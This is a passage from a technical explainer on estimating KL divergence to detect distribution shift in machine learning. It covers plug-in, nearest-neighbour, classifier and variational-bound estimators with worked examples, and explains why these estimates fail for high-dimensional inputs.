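Suppose there are only two levels of detail, coarse and fine, and E is 1 for both. The training lens transmits each at strength 0.2 and the new lens transmits each at 0.8. Then ε rises from 0.04 to 0.64, and σ is 4. If we swap the lenses, ε falls by the same amount and σ is 0.25. Networks improved on new data in cases like the first and got worse in cases like the second.

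In the 72,864 tests, the networks' loss changed smoothly with these two quantities. Performance stayed about the same when overlap was close to 1 and the amount of information barely changed, and it worsened when overlap was lower or a lot of information was lost. The paper shows this pattern in plots and gives no average forecasting error, but the measures distinguish harmful shifts from helpful ones, which KL could not.

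These measures have an advantage because they use the lens settings, which the simulation supplied but which are hard to measure precisely in a real laboratory. The measures failed when the nanoparticles themselves changed. The researchers trained another 4,608 networks on crystals of different materials, including copper, silver and iron oxide, and adjusted the measures for the crystal structure. Performance no longer varied smoothly or consistently with the measures. Rangel DaCosta and Scott say they know of no general method that successfully predicts out-of-distribution performance without such specialist knowledge.

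### Current language models

DistilBERT and RoBERTa are small by today's standards, and the word-frequency results may not carry over to a chatbot trained on a large part of the web. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares the prompts available during training with those that users write after a model's release. It uses four measures because nobody knows the true distribution of prompts. One, MAUVE, groups texts by their neural-network representations and summarises the KL divergences between each data set and mixtures of the two. Prompts shifted significantly over time, between groups of users and between regions. Predicting drops in performance is therefore a practical problem for chatbots, but a measurable shift in prompts doesn't by itself imply worse answers.

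Some researchers define shift by how much it harms performance, so a large shift is harmful by definition. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studies strong models that learn from the labels of weaker ones, and defines shift as the rise in a model's average loss. On 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the strong model performed worse than the weak model that had taught it. This definition is useful for designing experiments, but it can't give an early warning, because an engineer can't calculate the loss on new data without labels for it.

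KL divergence does track accuracy closely when it compares the outputs of an altered model with those of the original, a setting easily confused with shift between training and out-of-distribution data. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) studies quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. In one experiment, it added increasing amounts of noise to six language models and calculated the KL divergence between the outputs of the altered and original models. Accuracy on tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval stayed at its original level while the divergence was below 0.01, then fell roughly in a straight line as the divergence grew. The relationship was regular enough to set a KL limit from a single benchmark measurement.

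That experiment compares two models' predictions on the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions and the correct answers stay fixed. When the data shift, the model stays the same but the questions change, and the divergence between the inputs includes differences that may not affect the model's predictions. A limit such as 0.01 for quantization therefore can't be used as an alarm threshold for new data.

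## How is the divergence estimated from samples?

Most of the examples so far started from known distributions. In practice, an engineer doesn't know the densities p and q in the formula and has only m new inputs x₁, …, x_m drawn from P and n training inputs z₁, …, z_n drawn from Q.

D(P‖Q) is the average of ln[p(x)/q(x)] over new data, so if the density ratio p(x)/q(x) were known, averaging its logarithm over the m new samples would give an unbiased estimate. For example, if P = N(1, 1) and Q = N(0, 1), normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 1 and 0, the true divergence is 0.5 nats. The log ratio at x is x − 0.5, which has a standard deviation of 1 under P, so an estimate from 1,000 new samples would have a standard error of 0.03 nats. Real methods must also estimate the ratio, which adds further error.

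In *Universal Estimation of Information Measures for Analog Sources*, Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú (2008) survey such methods and look for estimators that are consistent without any prior knowledge of p and q. An estimator is consistent if its estimate approaches the true value as the number of samples grows. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy at any particular sample size, and no sample size is enough for every pair of densities. Zhao and Lai show why in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, using densities shaped like staircases. Suppose Q is uniform on [0, 1]. Divide the interval into a billion equal steps, and let P have density 2 on a random half of them and 0 on the rest. The divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but 1,000 samples from P look just like 1,000 samples from Q. Every method therefore has to assume something about the densities or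 their ratio, usually that they are smooth.

### Fitting a density to each sample

The plug-in method estimates p from the new samples and q from the training samples, then puts both estimates into the definition. For Gaussians, it puts the two samples' means and covariance matrices into the formula given earlier.

For N(1, 1) and N(0, 1), with 1,000 samples of each, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05 nats. The estimate is also biased upward, because two fits to finite samples always differ a little. A Gaussian in d dimensions has d + d(d + 1)/2 free parameters. With no shift, the average estimate from samples of size m and n is roughly half the number of parameters times (1/m + 1/n), which is about 0.07 nats in ten dimensions with 1,000 samples of each.

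More data won't correct a wrong assumption about a distribution's shape. The entropy gap described by Çadırcı and Singull (2026) in *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* can be used to check whether a Gaussian shape is reasonable. Among all densities with covariance matrix Σ, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, ½ ln[(2πe)^d det Σ]. The divergence of any such density from the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance equals the difference between their entropies. Çadırcı and Singull compute the Gaussian entropy from the sample covariance and subtract an estimate of the data's own entropy that does not assume a Gaussian shape. To decide how large a gap suggests the data are not Gaussian, they draw many artificial samples from the fitted Gaussian and compute the gap for each. An engineer could run this test on both data sets before relying on the Gaussian formula.

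Kernel density estimates are more flexible. They place a small bump on every sample and add the bumps up. An engineer can then average the estimated log ratio over the new samples, but must leave out each sample's own bump when estimating p at that sample, or the estimate will be too high. The estimate of q is unreliable far from the training data. If the bumps are Gaussian and a new input lies ten bump widths from the nearest training sample, ln q at that input is below −50, ignoring constants. This value depends almost entirely on the chosen bump width rather than on the data.

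For categories, the plug-in estimate uses observed shares, and empty training categories make it infinite, as they do for binned data. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, add a constant c to every training count, so that with k categories the estimated share of category i is

(count of i + c) / (n + kc).

This sets a minimum that shrinks as the training sample grows. With 10,000 training pictures and c = 1, the minimum is about 1 in 10,000.

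The remedy can't supply information that the sample lacks. Suppose wolves appear in half the new pictures. The divergence is 6.2 nats if they appear in one in a million training pictures and 10.8 nats if they appear in one in 10 billion, but a sample of 10,000 training pictures will almost certainly include no wolves in either case. Bu and colleagues prove that without a limit on the ratio P/Q, the worst-case error is infinite for any sample size, even with two categories. If the ratio never exceeds f and there are k categories, their estimator needs many more than k new samples and many more than kf training samples. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a largest ratio of 100, that means well over a million words of training text.

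### Comparing distances to neighbours

The nearest-neighbour method estimates the divergence without fitting whole densities. It relies on the fact that the density is high where samples lie close together. *A nearest-neighbor approach to estimating divergence between continuous random vectors* (2006) introduced an early version, which Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú (2009) developed further in *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances*.

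Take a new sample x_i and choose a small whole number k. Let r_i be the distance from x_i to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new samples, and s_i the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training samples. A ball of radius r_i around x_i holds k of the other m − 1 new samples, so it holds a share of about k/(m − 1) of P. Dividing by the ball's volume gives a local density. The same reasoning with s_i and the n training samples gives q:

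p̂(x_i) = k / [(m − 1) V r_i^d] and q̂(x_i) = k / [n V s_i^d],

where d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In the ratio, k and V cancel. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the new samples leaves

D̂ = (d/m) Σ ln(s_i / r_i) + ln[ n / (m − 1) ].

The sum is large when new samples lie closer to one another than to the training data. The factor d is there because volume grows as the d-th power of the radius. The last term corrects for unequal sample sizes, since neighbours are closer in a larger sample whatever its distribution.

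Suppose there are three new samples, at 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6, and four training samples, at −0.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. With k = 1, the distances are as follows.

| New sample | Nearest other new sample, r | Nearest training sample, s | ln(s/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 |

The average logarithm is −1.57 and the correction is ln(4/2) = 0.69, so the estimate is −0.88 nats. A true divergence is never negative, but the proof requires densities that integrate to one. The local values p̂ and q̂ come from separate balls around separate points and need not be values of any such pair of densities, so the average of their log ratio can be negative.

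Negative estimates should be kept when checking for shift. Pérez-Cruz shows in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Estimation of Continuous Distributions* that the estimator is unbiased when P and Q are the same. Its estimates then vary around zero, so some are negative, and rounding those up to zero would create a false shift on average. He suggests measuring how much the estimates vary between samples from the same distribution and using that spread to set an alarm threshold. In his test on images of handwritten digits, estimates between two samples of threes averaged close to zero, while threes against twos gave about 260 nats. He didn't believe that 260 was the true divergence, partly because his repeated samples came from only about 7,000 images of each digit, but 20 images of each were enough to tell the two digits apart.

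The method works with a fixed k even though the local density estimates stay noisy however many samples there are. With k = 1, each estimate depends on a single distance. Pérez-Cruz shows that the ratio p/p̂ converges to a distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/k. For k = 1, the logarithm of this ratio averages −0.577. The same constant appears in the error of ln q̂, so the two cancel in the difference. *Estimation of Information Theoretic Measures for Continuous Random Variables* (Pérez-Cruz, 2008) shows that the estimates fail to converge if k grows in proportion to the sample, because the distances to the kth neighbor then don't shrink toward zero. A smaller k gives less bias but more noise, and Çadırcı and Singull mention 3, 5 and 10 as common choices.

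The cancellation occurs only when both local densities are estimated. Someone who knows q exactly, perhaps from a simulator, might use the formula only for p̂ and keep the exact q. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) shows that this version stays biased even with unlimited data. For k = 1, the divergence estimate is 0.577 nats too high, and subtracting that constant removes the bias.

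The remaining bias comes mostly from places where samples are scarce. Pérez-Cruz compared a wide two-dimensional Gaussian with a narrower one centred elsewhere. The Gaussian formula gives a divergence of 1.77 nats with the wide one first and 0.63 with the narrow one first. His estimates of the smaller value converged much faster. With the wide distribution first, many of its samples fall where the narrow one has few, so the ball around such a point must extend back towards the dense region to include a neighbour. This makes q̂ too high and the estimated divergence too low. That is a problem for a safety alarm, which is meant to detect new data that spread beyond the training data.

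Zhao and Lai find a similar tail effect for smooth densities. For densities that stop abruptly, they find another error, which arises when part of the ball extends past the edge. Their bounds on both errors shrink more slowly with sample size in higher dimensions, but they prove that no other method can achieve a much better rate under the same assumptions.

The estimate is finite even when the training data and new data don't overlap and the true divergence is infinite. For training data uniform on [0, 1] and new data uniform on [1, 2], the estimate is about 7.2 nats with 1,000 samples of each and 9.5 nats with 10,000. If the estimate keeps rising as samples are added, P may extend outside the support of Q.

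The formula fails when values repeat, because a distance of zero makes a logarithm infinite, so it suits continuous measurements better than rounded ones. The estimate also depends on units, because rescaling one coordinate changes which samples are neighbours, even though the true divergence stays the same.

The estimate is an average over new samples, so the spread of the averaged terms gives a rough standard error, which accounts for noise but not bias. The physics paper *Irreversibility and symmetry breaking in the creation and annihilation of defects* (2025) uses the method and estimates its error in this way.

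### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

A classifier can learn the density ratio without estimating either density. Pool the samples, mark the new ones 1 and the training ones 0, and train a model to predict the mark. Let c(x) be its predicted probability that an input x is new. In the pool, new inputs near x occur in proportion to m p(x) and training inputs in proportion to n q(x), so an ideal classifier has odds of

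c(x) / [1 − c(x)] = m p(x) / [n q(x)].

Taking logarithms and moving the sample sizes to the other side gives

ln[ p(x)/q(x) ] = ln[ c(x) / (1 − c(x)) ] + ln(n/m).

The average of the right-hand side over new samples estimates D(P‖Q). Its average over training samples, with the sign reversed, estimates D(Q‖P).

Suppose there are 9,000 training pictures and 1,000 new ones, and the classifier gives one picture a 25% chance of being new. The log-odds are negative (−1.10) only because new pictures make up 10% of the pool. Adding ln 9 = 2.20 to correct for this gives 1.10, so the picture is three times as likely under P as under Q. Leaving out the correction would lower the divergence estimate by 2.2 nats. The correction is unnecessary if the two classes have equal total weight in training.

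For N(1, 1) and N(0, 1) with equal sample sizes, the ideal log-odds are x − 0.5, which is linear in x, so ordinary logistic regression can fit them. If the variances differ, the log ratio contains an x² term that a linear model can't fit.

The classifier's probabilities must be correct, which is a stricter requirement than accuracy. Suppose an overconfident classifier gives log-odds of 2x − 1, twice the correct value. It still switches from "training" to "new" at x = 0.5 and is still right 69% of the time, but its average log-odds on new data are 1 nat, double the true divergence. The classifier should also be evaluated on held-out samples, because a flexible model can memorise the labels and give extreme odds to inputs it was trained on.

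The estimate becomes less reliable when the classifier can easily separate the two samples. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, trained a classifier on samples from two narrow bell curves centred on −1 and 1. It separated them easily, but its estimates of the density ratio were completely wrong. The cause is the training loss. Once the log-odds for a correctly classified input reach 20, the loss on that input is about two billionths, so raising the log-odds to 50 barely reduces it. The data therefore provide very little evidence about which value is right, even though the divergence estimate depends on it.

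### Maximising a lower bound

Another approach turns estimation into a search for a function f, called the critic, that assigns a number to each input. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, state the bound on which many of these methods rest, due to the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan:

D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[f(x)] − ln E_Q[e^f(x)].

The right side is large when the critic is high on new data and low on training data. It can't exceed the divergence, which can be shown by multiplying q(x) by e^f(x) and dividing by E_Q[e^f] to get a new normalized distribution, Q_f. Replacing Q with Q_f in the definition of the divergence shows that the gap between the two sides is D(P‖Q_f), which is never negative. The two sides are equal when Q_f equals P, which happens when f is the log density ratio plus any constant.

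Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, use a different form. Written with f as the logarithm of their function g, it is

D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[e^f(x)] + 1.

Since ln t ≤ t − 1, this bound is never higher than the Donsker–Varadhan value for the same critic f. It equals the divergence only when f is the log density ratio with no added constant, so exponentiating the best critic gives the density ratio directly.

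For P = N(1, 1) and Q = N(0, 1), both forms have exact values, because E_Q[e^(ax)] is e^(a²/2).

| Critic f(x) | E_P[f] | Donsker–Varadhan | Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x | 1 | 0.5 | 0.351 |
| 0.5x | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.367 |
| 2x − 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.718 |

The true log ratio, x − 0.5, gives 0.5 in both forms. Dropping the constant leaves the first form unchanged but lowers the second by 0.149 nats. The critic 0.5x has the same average on new data as the true log ratio, but E_Q[e^(0.5x)] is e^0.125, so the first form gives 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. The missing 0.125 nats is the divergence of P from Q_f, which here is N(0.5, 1). For the overconfident classifier in the last row, averaging the log-odds gave 1 nat, but both bounds are much lower because the log-odds are exaggerated. Anyone who estimates the divergence with a classifier can check the result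 by using the corrected log-odds as the critic in one of these bounds.

Sample averages replace E_P and E_Q, and an optimiser adjusts the critic to maximise the result. The critic is often a neural network. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan instead used functions built from a kernel, which makes the search a convex problem, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a poor local maximum. They require a set of functions large enough to contain the true ratio but small enough for estimation to be possible. Since nobody knows in advance how complex the true ratio is, their practical version subtracts a penalty for complexity.

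Garg, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *In- or Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dual Divergence Estimation*, use the Donsker–Varadhan form to measure shift. They treat the test set as samples from P and a set of known in-distribution data as samples from Q. For each test set, they fit a new critic that takes features from a trained image network as input.

### When the critic overfits

Both bounds hold for exact expectations. On samples, the Donsker–Varadhan form becomes

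(1/m) Σ f(x_i) − ln[ (1/n) Σ e^f(z_j) ],

and this can exceed the true divergence by any amount. Suppose a critic has memorised the data and gives 50 to every new sample and 0 to everything else. The first average is 50 and the second term is ln 1 = 0, so the estimate is 50 nats, even if P and Q are identical. The critic's exact bound is zero, because further draws from a continuous P will practically never hit the memorised points. No theorem has failed here. The optimiser picked the critic because it did well on these particular samples, so its averages on them no longer represent its averages over P and Q.

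Milder overfitting also inflates the estimate. Suppose P and Q are the same Gaussian with 100 independent coordinates, so the true divergence is zero, and the critic is a weighted sum of the coordinates. With 1,000 samples from each, the weights that maximize the estimate give roughly 0.1 nats on average, only because the samples differ by chance.

The usual remedy is to split both data sets, fit the critic on one part and compute the bound on the other. The memorising critic then gives 0 to nearly every held-out sample, and the estimate falls from 50 to zero. A large drop from the fitted part to the held-out part is a clear sign of overfitting. Because the critic is fitted without the held-out samples, the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan value computed on them is, on average, at most the true divergence. One can also swap the parts and average the two results, so that all the data is used for both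 fitting and evaluation.

Even with held-out data, a single estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the divergence. With 500 held-out samples of each kind and the perfect critic x − 0.5, the Donsker–Varadhan estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 nats, so it will exceed the true divergence of 0.5 nats about half the time. The estimate also has a slight upward bias, because it subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is on average below the logarithm of the true average.

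The error grows quickly with the shift. McAllester and Stratos trace it to E_Q[e^f], an average that very rare training inputs can dominate. If the mean of P moves from 1 to 3, the true divergence is 4.5 nats and the best critic is 3x − 4.5. Only about one in 740 training inputs is above 3, but these inputs contribute half of E_Q[e^f]. About half of all held-out sets of 500 contain none of them, and the estimates from those sets average at least 0.69 nats too high, even with the best critic and no overfitting.

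### What each method needs and returns

| Method | Needs | Returns | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted densities | A family of densities that suits both data sets | Two densities and a divergence, never negative for Gaussian fits | Wrong at any sample size if the shape is wrong |
| Nearest neighbours | Continuous inputs, a sensible distance and a choice of k | A single number, which may be negative | Too low where new inputs fall among few training samples |
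| Classifier | Accurate probabilities, a correction for sample sizes and held-out data | A log density ratio for any input, and its average | Unreliable ratios when the data sets are easy to separate |
| Lower bound | A flexible critic, an optimiser and held-out data | A critic and an estimate of a lower bound | Too low with a weak critic, too high with overfitting or missed rare inputs |

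## Why do the estimates fail for high-dimensional inputs?

A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and a sentence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 is one of 10⁸⁰ possible sequences. For inputs like these, a divergence estimate can be wrong by tens of nats. Small differences add up over many coordinates, so the true divergence is often large, and the training sample is then too small to show how rarely Q produces inputs like the new ones. If P produces inputs outside the support of Q, the true divergence is infinite, so every finite estimate is wrong.

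### Growth with dimension

Suppose all coordinates are independent Gaussians and the mean of each shifts by 0.2 standard deviations. Each coordinate then contributes 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats to the divergence. The last column shows the best possible classifier's error rate when judging whether a single input is new, if new and training inputs are equally common.

| Coordinates | D(P‖Q) in nats | Errors of the best classifier |
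|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 46% |
| 100 | 2 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 3,072 (a 32 × 32 colour image) | 61 | 1 in 67 million |

Real pixels are correlated, and correlation can raise or lower the total divergence. Suppose every pair of the 3,072 coordinates has a correlation of 0.5. If all the means rise together, the divergence is only 0.04 nats, because training inputs already vary a lot in that direction. If half the means rise and the other half fall, the divergence is 123 nats.

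Researchers often test estimators on mutual information, the KL divergence of the joint distribution of two variables from the distribution they would have if they were independent. Mutual information grows with dimension in the same way. For 128 independent pairs of Gaussian coordinates, it is 18.4 nats if the correlation within each pair is 0.5 and 106.3 nats if it is 0.9. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch et al., 2019) gives an example closer to real data, in which the mutual information between successive video frames increases with the number of objects in the scene.

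The hard part is learning the density ratio from samples. If the ratio is known, even a large divergence isn't hard to estimate. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 6.3 nats over new inputs, so averaging it over 1,000 of them would estimate the true value of 20 nats with a standard error of 0.2.

### Too few training inputs near the new data

A typical new input has a log ratio of about D(P‖Q), which makes it about e^D times as likely under P as under Q. Such inputs appear about once in e^D training samples, or once in 485 million when D is 20 nats. This estimate is rough because the log ratio varies between inputs. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, only about one training input in 8 billion has a log ratio at least as high as the average for new inputs.

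The same exponential appears when someone reweights training data to imitate new data, a technique called importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about e^(D(P‖Q)) samples from Q are necessary and sufficient for accurate results in a fairly general setting. Knowing the exact weights doesn't lower this requirement. Weighting each training loss by the density ratio avoids the need for new labels when the labelling rule is unchanged, but it is therefore practical only when the divergence is small.

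Methods that estimate local densities have a further problem in high dimensions, where samples are all far apart. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* states that density estimation generally needs a sample size that grows exponentially with the dimension, which limits these methods on generic high-dimensional data.

The nearest-neighbour estimate, for example, averages the log ratio of two distances and multiplies the result by the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and 50,000 samples each of training and new data, a new input is about 41.6 units from the nearest training input and about 41.2 from the nearest other new input. The estimate is then about 10 nats, half the true value. A 1% error in the ratio of the distances would change it by about 10 nats.

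### A ceiling on what a sample can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos proved that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can guarantee that the divergence is large.

Their theorem assumes that the engineer knows P exactly and has N independent samples from Q, which is more than she usually has. She wants a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound on D(P‖Q), meaning a formula that computes a number B from this information such that, for every P and Q, B is no larger than D(P‖Q) with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem states that for any such formula, any Q and any N of at least 2, B is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

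With 50,000 samples, the ceiling is 10.8 nats. If δ is 1%, the formula gives at most 10.8 nats at least 96% of the time, even if the true divergence is 20, 61 or infinite. Raising the ceiling to 20 nats would take 485 million samples, and raising it to 61 would take more than 10²⁶.

The proof compares Q with a distribution that a sample can hardly tell apart from it. Let

Q′ = (1 − 1/N) Q + (1/N) P.

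Q′ gives every input at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so the ratio P/Q′ is never above N and D(P‖Q′) is at most ln N. But N samples from Q′ may contain nothing from the added part. The probability of this is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 25% and close to 37% when N is large. When this happens, the samples look exactly like samples from Q.

The formula must also be valid for Q′, so B can exceed ln N in at most a fraction δ of samples from Q′. At least a quarter of these samples contain nothing from the added part. Even if all the failures occur in that group, B exceeds ln N in at most a fraction 4δ of it. Samples in the group have the same distribution as samples from Q, so B can exceed ln N in at most a fraction 4δ of samples from Q.

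In practice, the engineer has only samples from P, and knowing less about P can't raise the ceiling of ln n. Ozair and colleagues restate the theorem for n samples from each distribution, with the same ceiling.

It is also possible to get close to the ceiling. Suppose an engineer chooses a region that contains every input P can produce, then draws 50,000 fresh training inputs and finds none inside it. With 95% confidence, the region's probability under Q is at most 3 in 50,000. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence is then at least ln(50,000/3), or 9.7 nats. This is ample evidence of a shift, but the true value could be 10 nats or 1,000.

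The theorem corrected a claim in the 2018 paper that introduced MINE, a popular neural-network estimator, that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to the paper's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true mean when the values lie in a known range. The paper used the range of the critic f, but the estimate depends on e^f, whose range is exponentially larger.

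### Rare training values

The theorem limits guaranteed lower bounds. For estimates that could be too high or too low, Bu and colleagues proved that the worst-case error is infinite at any sample size when the ratio P/Q is unbounded.

In the earlier example, where half the new pictures show wolves, the divergence grows without limit as wolves become rarer in the training distribution. It is 5.1 nats if their share is one in 100,000, but about 25,000 nats if it is e^(−50,000). A sample of 50,000 training pictures may well contain no wolves in either case. Any estimate from such a sample would be the same in both cases, so it must be wrong by thousands of nats in at least one of them.

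A limit on the ratio rules out such cases. Bu and colleagues constructed an estimator for this setting and proved that its worst-case error is the lowest possible under their conditions, up to a constant factor. It needs fewer samples than the method of adding a constant to every training count, by a factor of about ln k for k categories, or about 9 for a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

That helps with word counts, but not with whole images. A small colour picture contains 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7,398 possible pictures, far too many to treat each one as a category. Estimating the divergence for images therefore requires assuming that what is learned from one picture applies to others.

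### What assumptions make possible

McAllester and Stratos's ceiling applies only to guarantees that hold for every pair of distributions. With the right assumption, an estimate above ln N can be very accurate. If the engineer knows that both data sets are Gaussian, with independent coordinates and unit variances, she needs to estimate only the two means. With 1,000 coordinates and 50,000 samples from each distribution, her estimate would be about 20.02 nats, with a standard error of 0.04. Without the assumption, the same samples can guarantee only 10.8 nats.

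Assuming only that the data are Gaussian is much less useful, because an analyst must then also estimate the covariance matrices. Sampling noise in those matrices adds about 10 nats to the average estimate. With 3,072 coordinates, it adds about 100 nats even if there is no shift. She can calculate and subtract this bias if the data are truly Gaussian, but images are not.

McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on the 128 Gaussian pairs, training each for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 samples. The first two estimators in the table maximise the lower bounds from the previous section. Contrastive predictive coding maximises another bound, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of comparison samples. The estimates in the last column come from fitting Gaussian densities and subtracting one entropy from another.

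| True value | Donsker–Varadhan | Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan | Contrastive predictive coding | Fitted Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

Contrastive predictive coding cannot produce an estimate above 4.85 nats, the natural logarithm of 128. The first two methods can, but they were very unstable. McAllester and Stratos tuned every method's settings using the true value, which is unknown for real data, so the table shows each method at its best.

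The fitted densities did well because the assumption suited the data. Replacing the Gaussians with logistic distributions, which have heavier tails, still gave 104.16 for the largest value, so the assumption didn't have to be exactly right. But logistic distributions are similar to Gaussians, so the experiment is little evidence of how well densities fitted to photographs would do. The difference between two estimated entropies can also be too high or too low, so it is not a bound.

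### Classifiers beyond about 20 nats

Classifiers can also make useful estimates above the ceiling, but Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found a limit in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. Density ratios from a classifier were usually accurate when the divergence was below about 20 nats and often severely inaccurate above it. They call this failure the "density-chasm problem" and attribute it to the weak training signal described in the previous section.

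One test compared Gaussian coordinates, correlated in pairs at 0.8, with independent ones, using 100,000 training samples. Each pair contributed 0.51 nats, so about 80 coordinates were enough to reach 20 nats. Above that value, estimates from a single classifier became severely inaccurate. At 320 coordinates, the true value was about 82 nats. The logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5, so the classifier did better than any guaranteed bound could. It had an advantage because its log-odds were a quadratic function of the input, which is the correct form for these Gaussians.

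The failure might have come from a poor model or a poor optimiser. To rule these out, Rhodes and his co-authors built an example with one unknown parameter. P and Q are Gaussians with mean zero, but P has a standard deviation of one millionth and Q has a standard deviation of 1. The log ratio is

ln[ p(x)/q(x) ] = 13.8 − wx²,

where the true w is about 500 billion. They gave the classifier the correct constant, 13.8, and found the best w by trying values across a grid. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the best-fitting w was still far from the true one. Since the model had the right form and the search was exhaustive, only sampling error could explain this.

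The estimates fail because there is a gap between the samples from P and those from Q. Nearly all samples from P lie within 0.000004 of zero, while the nearest of 10,000 samples from Q is typically about 0.0001 from zero. Any w that makes the log ratio fall steeply enough across this gap separates the samples almost perfectly, even if w is hundreds of times too small. More data narrows the gap only slowly. In the experiment, the error in the logarithm of w fell linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. Two other common losses gave the same result.

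This example shows the failure of the ratio estimate better than that of the divergence estimate. D(P‖Q) is 13.3 nats, and because the classifier is given the correct constant, a w that is far too small raises the estimate to at most 13.8. But the estimated ratio is badly wrong at inputs just outside P. At x = 0.00001, ten standard deviations from the centre of P, the true log ratio is −36, but a w that is a hundred times too small gives an estimate of 13.3. Since the ratio estimate failed at a divergence of 13.3 nats, 20 nats is not a sharp limit.

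Recent work still treats the problem as unsolved for direct estimates. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) explains that when the ratio is extreme over most of the support, it takes many samples to tell a good estimator from a bad one. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) raises the dimension of its Gaussian tests to make the task harder, since the true value grows with dimension. Even methods that use intermediate distributions between the two being compared can fail. In tests reported in *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025), one earlier method had a typical error of about 17 nats when the true value was 20, and another had an error of about 22 when it was 40. These tests allowed only two evaluations of the network per estimate, a severe restriction for methods of this kind.

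### Failures in low dimensions

A classifier's estimate can fail for reasons other than high dimension. In *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018) trained classifiers to separate pairs of Gaussians with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 dimensions and compared the estimated divergences with the true ones. They used a four-layer network, trained it for a million steps and averaged the results over ten runs. The estimates were inaccurate in every case, probably because the network's probabilities were inaccurate, since even in one dimension, where neither the number of coordinates nor a lack of overlap forces an error, the estimate was wrong.

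They also used the classifier as a training signal to move one Gaussian closer to the other. This worked in 1 and 10 dimensions but failed in 1,000, even with 100 million parameters in the classifier. The results for 100 dimensions are less clear because training diverged according to the text, but apparently converged under some settings according to the captions. An inaccurate estimate of the divergence can therefore still be useful for training, although less reliably as the dimension grows.

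A second experiment shows how much the classifier's design matters. Rosca and her co-authors trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. They measured the divergence of these lists from a standard Gaussian. For coloured digits, with 50 numbers per image, a slow numerical calculation gave 12.3 nats. The classifiers gave the following estimates.

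| Classifier | Estimate in nats |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | 2.3 |
| 4 layers | 3.3 |
| 4 layers, with a penalty on steep gradients | 3.1 |
| 4 layers, with noise added inside the network | 25,812.8 |

For face images represented by 100 numbers each, the numerical calculation gave 100.3 nats. Six classifiers gave estimates between 14.8 and 19.0, and a seventh, with added noise, gave 720,140.9. According to Rosca and colleagues, the noise helped the classifier separate the two sources but made it overconfident. Choosing the most accurate classifier would therefore have given the worst estimate of the divergence.

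An engineer could also mistake the close agreement among the other six classifiers for evidence that their estimates are correct. Changing the number of layers or the learning rate barely moved the estimate, yet all six estimates were more than 80 nats too low.

### Data near low-dimensional sets

For images, the true divergence may itself be infinite, because realistic pictures occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, edges continue, and a few factors, such as pose and lighting, account for much of the variation. If the training images lie exactly on a low-dimensional set, almost any small change moves an image off it. Even if the sets for P and Q cross, as two lines in a plane cross at a single point, the overlap may have zero probability under both distributions, which makes the divergence infinite.

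*Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) lists a "support-chasm problem" separately from the density chasm. The distinction is useful because drawing more samples from Q can eventually produce a kind of training input that is rare under Q, but not one that Q never produces.

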